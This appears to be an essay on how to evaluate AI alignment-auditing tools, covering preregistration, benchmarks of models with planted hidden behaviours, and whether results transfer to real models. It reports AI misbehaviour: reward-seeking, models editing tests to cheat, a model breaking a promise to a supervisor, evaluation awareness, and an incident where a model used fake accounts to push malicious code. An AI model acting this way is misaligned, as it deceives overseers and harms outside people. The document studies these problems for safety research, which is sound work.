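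Lange and colleagues argue that the first evaluation of a new method is nearly always exploratory. Its developers have little earlier evidence on which to base a hypothesis, want the method to succeed, and have often used the same test cases while creating it. By this standard, most results on auditing tools are exploratory, including the successes of activation oracles and text completion. In the four-phase scheme of Heinze and colleagues, a paper introducing a method belongs to one of the first two phases, and confirmation comes later, ideally from other people.

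Preregistration helps readers tell exploratory research from confirmatory research, because they can compare the report with the dated plan. It also stops researchers from changing a criterion without noticing. The main drawback is the time it takes to write the plan, although much of the text can go straight into the paper's methods section. Preregistration does not prevent cheating, because a researcher can run the experiment, find a favourable design and then register it. Pawel, Kook and Reeve also admit that nobody knows how well it works for simulation studies, since the evidence for its benefits comes from other fields.

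**Blinding the analysis** takes less work. One person replaces the method names with letters, and the others finish the analysis before learning which letter stands for which method. This works for tables of scores, but it would be hard with transcripts from an auditing agent, because the format of the outputs would reveal the method. For example, an activation oracle's answers look nothing like the word lists from a logit lens.

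**Neutral comparisons** are studies by researchers who have no method to promote and know all the methods about equally well. These researchers may be hard to find in a small field. One alternative is to invite each tool's developers to tune it on the same development models, then have someone else run the test. This takes more coordination, and a comparison of existing tools is usually harder to publish than a new tool.

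### Separating test builders from tool builders

In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026) propose a more permanent division of labour. A research community would collect the existing test cases, methods and performance measures for a task in one public benchmark. Researchers with a new method would run it on the stored test cases and add the results, while those with a new kind of test case would submit it separately and run the existing methods on it. Developers would no longer need to invent test cases for their own methods, and designing good test cases would become a contribution in its own right.

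They built a prototype for methods that correct meta-analyses for publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more often than others. It combines four sets of test cases from earlier papers. One recent method, p-uniform*, did about as well as similar methods on two of the sets but behaved erratically on the other two. A paper that tested it on only the first two sets would not have shown this.

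The prototype also shows how hard it is to separate the roles completely. Bartoš is an author of RoBMA, one of the methods in the benchmark. The paper discloses this and adds that other researchers had developed all the test cases. But Bartoš and his coauthors chose some new performance measures. One of these divides the chance of a significant result when there is an effect by the chance of one when there is no effect, and RoBMA was the only method that did not score poorly on it on average. The measure is sensible and this is not evidence of bias, but it suggests that whoever separates test builders from method builders should also decide who chooses the measures.

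Living benchmarks have other problems. Developers may tune their methods to the leaderboard, and a contributor can shift the overall ranking by adding many similar test cases. Maintainers also gain a lot of influence. Bartoš and colleagues suggest hosting everything publicly, so others can copy the benchmark and continue it if necessary.

TrojAI already separated the roles in this way, and its contractors never saw the secret test models. A public benchmark of planted models would need a similar secret set, because new language models may learn the published behaviours from their training data. The benchmark would also take more work to maintain than a statistical one. At 16 runs per model, adding one tool to *AuditBench* takes 896 investigations, and adding one planted model means running every existing tool on it.

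### Whether preregistration is too slow

The usual objection to preregistration is that early research moves too fast for it. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen some results, and a new language model can make a plan obsolete within months. Even Siepe and colleagues, who developed a preregistration template for simulation studies, write that requiring preregistration for early exploratory studies may be unreasonable and could slow the field down. Some critics go further and argue that a field without strong theories is not ready for confirmatory research.

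The reply to the first point is that a preregistered plan can change. Researchers can run a pilot study first, and can amend the plan later if they date and explain the change. Lange and colleagues answer the second point with the example of medicine, where large clinical trials often test drugs without a strong theory of why they work. These trials are still good confirmatory research because they build on earlier, exploratory stages.

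A team can preregister only part of its work by exploring freely on development models and then writing its plan before it opens the held-out models.

 

Holding out models for testing matters more here than in statistics, where fresh test data are easy to get. A team that has tuned a tool on all its model organisms must either train new ones or publish a result that readers cannot distinguish from overfitting. Writing a one-page plan takes perhaps a day, which is little work compared with training dozens of models. A team that is only trying out ideas can skip the plan, call its results exploratory and report how many versions it tried.

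### A protocol for an auditing experiment

Siepe and colleagues' template, ADEMP-PreReg, lists questions under each ADEMP heading and gives example answers. The protocol below follows the headings of their worked example and adds rows on neutrality and amendments, as Lange and colleagues recommend. It completes the earlier plan for testing whether an activation oracle helps an auditing agent, but the agent now makes one guess instead of ten and may report that it found nothing, so false alarms can be counted. The training recipes also differ from those in *AuditBench*. All numbers are illustrative.

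| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Confirmatory. Test whether adding an activation oracle to chat access raises an agent's success rate. A gain of 10 percentage points would matter in practice. |
| Target population | Chat models of about 70 billion parameters with one narrow behaviour installed by fine-tuning and further training against disclosure. |
| Generating mechanism | 24 new behaviours, each installed with documents, demonstrations and preference pairs: 72 models. Another 24 models get similar training on ordinary data. Expression rates must be 50–70% on 400 fresh prompts. Each model gets at most three training attempts, and the team reports all failures. |
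| Estimand | The probability that the agent's single guess matches the installed behaviour, with the oracle minus without it. Behaviours and recipes have equal weight. |
| Methods | Chat alone, chat with the oracle, and chat with text completion and a helper model. All use the same agent and 25,000 tokens. The team tries 20 versions of each on the public *AuditBench* models, then fixes the prompts and the oracle's layer. |
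| Performance measures | Main result: the average paired difference between the oracle and chat alone, with a 95% interval calculated across behaviours. Also: results for each recipe, the comparison with text completion, and false alarms on the 24 clean models. |
| Repetitions | 10 runs per model and method, or 2,880 in total. If the difference varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error will be 4.1 points. |
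| Judge | One named model version with fixed instructions. Two people who don't know which method produced each guess label 200 of them, and the team reports the judge's error rates for each method. |
| Missing results | The team repeats a crashed run once. A second crash counts as a miss on planted models, and the team reports the number of crashes for each method. |
| Neutrality | Two team members developed the oracle. They do not choose the behaviours or see the test models before the team fixes all the settings. |
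| Computing | The team releases the code, seeds, software versions, model weights and transcripts. |
| Amendments | Each has a date, a reason, and a note on which results the team had already seen. |

With 24 behaviours, the 95% interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, so the experiment would often, but not always, detect a true gain of 10 points. If the team can't test that many behaviours, it should say in the plan that only a larger gain would be detectable.

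The amendments row covers unforeseen problems. Suppose the oracle's answers are so long that the agent runs out of tokens in a third of its investigations. The team could raise the limit to 40,000 tokens for all three methods and repeat every run. It would then record that it had already seen the oracle's scores, and publish the results under both limits.

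## Judging whether results carry over to real systems

A preregistered experiment on enough models with planted behaviours can show how well a tool finds those behaviours. Testing more models of the same kind won't show whether the tool would also find a behaviour that arose during ordinary training.

### What biologists ask of an animal model

Biologists judge an animal model of a disease by whether the animal's condition looks like the human disease (face validity), whether it has the same cause (construct validity), and whether treatments that work in the animal also work in patients (predictive validity). Patients care most about predictive validity, but it is the hardest to check in advance, so researchers often have to rely on the other two.

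They also tend to give symptoms more weight than causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes research on schizophrenia and autism in which scientists study traits they can measure in several species, such as poor working memory or altered social behaviour, rather than trying to reproduce the whole disorder in an animal. They do this even when the link between the trait and the disorder is uncertain.

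A result from a close relative may not carry over. Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, and researchers have used them to study how HIV causes disease, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the animals that fail to develop a disease the way humans do. A drug tested by checking whether infected chimpanzees stayed healthy could have looked effective even if it did nothing. The same mistake is possible with a model organism whose planted behaviour fades under any further training, because every remedy will seem to work on it.

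Some uses of a model don't require it to resemble real systems. Laboratories once used frogs as pregnancy tests because the frogs reacted to human hormones, and the test didn't require frogs to be a good model of human reproduction. A compiled model is useful in the same limited way when it exposes a reversed sign in a researcher's code.

When resemblance does matter, it helps to specify what the planted model is supposed to resemble and in what respect. In *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) distinguish an organism's representational scope, the range of other species it stands for, from its representational target, the phenomena researchers use it to study. A planted model might have a wide scope and a narrow target, as when it is used to study how all chat models store one kind of secret, or the reverse. Ankeny and Leonelli add that any projection from one species to another needs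 empirical support in the particular case. For example, biologists identified the genes that regulate programmed cell death in a small worm, which suggested what to look for in humans, but it took later research to show that humans have corresponding genes.

Researchers may be able to meet this requirement without already knowing the real system so well that they no longer need a substitute. In the worm example, checking whether humans have a particular gene is much easier than discovering its role in humans from scratch. Similarly, researchers can find the signature of a behaviour in a planted model, where they know the answer, and then search for that signature in a real model.

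### Training histories instead of common descent

Biologists have reason to expect, before checking, that mice and humans share a mechanism, because the two species have a common ancestor. Language models from different companies have no common ancestor to justify that expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for neural networks that scientists use in place of animals. It is unclear what these networks represent, because they share no evolutionary history with the animals. A planted model is a closer substitute than these networks are, because it stands in for another language model with a similar design and similar training text, but this similarity does not show that a planted behaviour and a natural one have the same mechanism.

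AI researchers can partly make up for this by testing suspected causes directly. Unlike biologists, who can't rerun evolution, a developer can repeat a training process with one suspected cause removed and see whether the behaviour still appears. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can compare the final model with its earlier versions. Outsiders can do this only when a developer releases the data and the saved copies, which the leading companies rarely do.

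*AuditBench* does unevenly on the three questions. Its models behave realistically, since a model trained to flatter users does flatter them. The cause of that behavior is unrealistic, because no real chatbot learned to flatter from 40,000 documents about PRISM-4. No one has tested whether the benchmark's results predict how well auditing tools work on natural faults. Researchers could test this by running the same tools on models with known natural faults and checking whether the tools rank in the same order.

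### How far an average depends on the mix of cases

Until someone has done that, readers can at least work out how much a benchmark's headline number depends on its choice of models. Suppose a tool succeeds at rate s_g on group g, and the group makes up a share w_g of the models. The benchmark's average is

A(w) = Σ w_g · s_g.

A different population has different shares v_g. The average then changes by at most

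|A(w) − A(v)| ≤ (s_max − s_min) · ½ Σ |w_g − v_g|,

where s_max and s_min are the tool's best and worst group results. The last factor is the fraction of models that would have to move between groups to turn one population into the other.

Text completion with a helper model, the best tool in *AuditBench*, succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall. This is the simple average of 84.6% on document-trained models and 31.4% on demonstration-trained ones, because the four training groups are the same size. If a fraction d of models resembles the document-trained ones and the rest resemble the demonstration-trained ones, the tool's expected success rate is (31.4 + 53.2d)%.

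| Share resembling document-trained models | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 36.7% |
| 25% | 44.7% |
| 50% (*AuditBench*) | 58.0% |
| 75% | 71.3% |
| 100% | 84.6% |

The tool succeeds more than half the time only if d is above 35%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training could create false confidence. When d is unknown, the accurate summary of the tool's performance is "31% to 85%, depending on how the model acquired the behaviour", with 58.0% as the result for an equal mix. Real models may resemble none of the groups, so the tool's success rate on them could fall outside that range.

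The same calculation applies to comparisons. If one tool beats another in every group, it wins on average whatever the mix. Otherwise the ranking reverses at some mix. White-box tools clearly helped only on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and did harm wherever that training was stronger. If document-trained and demonstration-trained models are equally common, white-box tools help on average only when roughly half or more of the models have the weaker training. Researchers could therefore find these tools helpful or harmful on average just by changing how many models of each kind they build.

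### A measure tested on planted models first

The best recent example of moving from planted models to real ones concerns reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, as long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to follow their intent.

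Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on synthetic documents claiming, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. They fine-tune another copy on documents that claim the opposite. If R₁ is the share of programs with double quotes from the first copy and R₂ is the share from the second, the measure is

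Δ = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader over users. The documents describe preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the model can't simply imitate what it reads.

To test the measure, the team trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One served the grader, one served users and one served OpenAI's leadership. The team then tried to use the measure to identify whom each model served.

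An early version, which used documents about only one authority at a time, failed this test because every organism responded about equally to every authority. The organisms' reasoning showed why. For example, the one that served OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. With an ordinary model, researchers could not have known that these results were wrong. The team then removed the ambiguity by setting two authorities against each other in the same documents.

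The new version identified the right authority for all three organisms on short Python problems. When the documents set the grader against users, for example, the grader-serving organism's choice of style shifted by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of coding tasks, the user-serving organism appeared to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism, because the original model already favoured the grader and separate tests showed that this organism had learned its preference least firmly. This is plausible, though a benchmark loses much of its value if researchers can explain away each wrong answer. Training had still shifted the measure towards users, so the evidence is stronger for using the measure to compare versions of a model than for using it to decide which authority a single model serves.

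The team next tested two models that it had not trained. Both came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The shift towards the grader's preferred style, averaged over three rival authorities, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood also had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

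The paper interprets results from a real training run only after that, using four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew as training continued, while its preferences among those other authorities changed much less. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late copy broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap, measured by Δ, grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

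Nobody knows the true level of reward-seeking in o3, so these numbers can't be scored like the organisms' results. Earlier research gives them some support, because it found that reasoning aloud about graders increased during the same run. On the team's own targeted tests, however, the two copies reasoned this way at nearly the same rate, 30% and 32%. The increase in Δ was also weaker or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

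Højmark and colleagues concede that their model organisms may not represent deeply ingrained reward-seeking well, because a small amount of fine-tuning probably teaches only surface patterns. They also had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results. If the measure finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking or the documents may not have worked, so a positive result on a real model is more informative than a negative one.

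### Failures that nobody planted

Models with natural faults avoid the objection that the fault is artificial, but researchers have less certainty about the right answer.

**Reward hacking.** In a November 2025 study cited by Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding a model for cheating in production-style training can make it misaligned more broadly. This is evidence that broader misalignment can emerge from training, which a model organism trained directly to misbehave cannot provide. Developers can reword the training instructions so that cheating no longer conflicts with them, but this helps only partly, and the model can still generalise badly. The reward-seeking measure gave the expected result on Redwood's cheating models. Its developers suggest using it as an early warning during training but have not shown that it would work as one.

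**Awareness of evaluation.** A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Some white-box methods developed on planted models find related signals in Claude models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish training environments that were easy to exploit from others. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

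These results are encouraging for probes and steering. But with a sleeper agent, researchers know which prompts contain the trigger, so they can count the ones a probe misses. Nobody has such a list for Opus 4.8, so the 5% might be most of the cases or a small fraction of them.

A recent incident shows why it matters whether results carry over to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real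 developer to approve malicious code. Investigators could see this misbehaviour in the run records. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models were aware of being tested.

Good behaviour in another test won't settle that dispute, because both explanations predict it. Researchers have built model organisms with planted evaluation awareness, so they can test whether a method suppresses the awareness in those models before applying it to the newer Claude models. If the misbehaviour then returned, that would point to evaluation awareness as the reason for the good behaviour, provided the method itself did not cause the misbehaviour.

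**Censored models.** Some Chinese companies train their openly released models not to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Researchers use these models as test cases because the censorship comes from a real company's training and the withheld facts can often be checked against public records. If a tool gets a model to state a fact that it denies in ordinary chat, researchers still have to show that the model knew the fact and was not guessing, for instance by asking for details that the question did not supply.

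The censorship is natural only in the sense that no alignment researcher planted it. The developers added it on purpose, so it may resemble a model organism's behaviour more than a goal that nobody intended. Outsiders can also easily guess which subjects it covers. These models are therefore good for testing whether a tool can extract a secret when the auditor knows the topic, but much less informative about whether it can find one when the topic is unknown.

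### Whether a safety assessment would notice a problem

Companies already rely on this kind of inference when they decide that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four arguments for this, and rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each one alone. One argument is based on the company's experience with adversarially designed training processes, so it depends on whether findings from such training apply to ordinary models.

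Several modest arguments add up to a strong one only if they would fail for different reasons. If two checks both fail because the model recognises tests, the second adds nothing. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This could weaken both the argument from its alignment tests and the one from its experience with earlier models.

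METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guess that Anthropic is right that the risk of catastrophe is low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

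METR's doubt is about the detection rate on real models. Let π be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a hidden fault. Let s be the chance that the audit finds such a fault, and f the chance that it falsely accuses a clean model. After a clean result, the probability of a fault is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

This example uses π = 10%, f = 5%, and the two *AuditBench* averages as rough values for s. If the model resembles the document-trained organisms, s is 84.6% and a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 1.8%. If it resembles the demonstration-trained ones, s is 31.4% and the probability falls only to 7.4%. The two audit reports would read the same, although the second result is much weaker evidence that the model has no fault. These values of s are generous because the *AuditBench* agent could make ten guesses.

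A company that cites a clean audit should therefore also state how often the same audit finds planted faults in each kind of planted model it has tried. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Testing the audit on planted models that were not used in the company's training process would at least show whether the audit can fail.

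### Planted models or present-day problems

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to develop methods mainly on planted models or on real problems in current models. Both approaches are proxies if the main concern is future systems.

The argument for planted models is that future systems will differ from present ones in predictable ways. They will be expensive to evaluate, more aware of their situation and possibly scheming against their testers. Researchers can give a planted model some of these properties now. For example, prefilling may work well today because models are not looking out for it, and more capable models will probably resist it better. Researchers could teach a planted model about prefilling, through its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then compare prefilling with white-box tools. The tools might rank in the opposite order to their ranking on ordinary models,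 but the new ranking could be a better guide to which ones will still work later.

The opposing argument is that real problems are less contrived, and that some properties expected of future systems are already here. Current models show awareness of their situation, and researchers can easily simulate expensive evaluations by limiting the number of runs. On this view, a planted model is fine for the narrow question it was built to answer, but it is a mistake to explore it freely and expect the findings to hold for other models, because much of what turns up will be a product of the fine-tuning.

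Biologists make a similar distinction. They sometimes choose a species because an unusual feature makes one problem easy to study, as with the squid, whose very large nerve fibre made electrical measurements much easier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such species usually do not support generalisations as standard model organisms can.

Both positions allow planted models for testing a specific property that researchers expect to see in future systems, and both favour real models for open-ended exploration, which can also make later planted models more realistic. They still disagree about whether most work on methods should use planted or real models. The better choice probably depends on whether a real example exists. For evaluation awareness, researchers can study released models and use planted ones to calibrate their tools. They have no confirmed example of a model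 that schemes competently and conceals it, so a planted model may be the only way to measure how often a tool fails to detect one.
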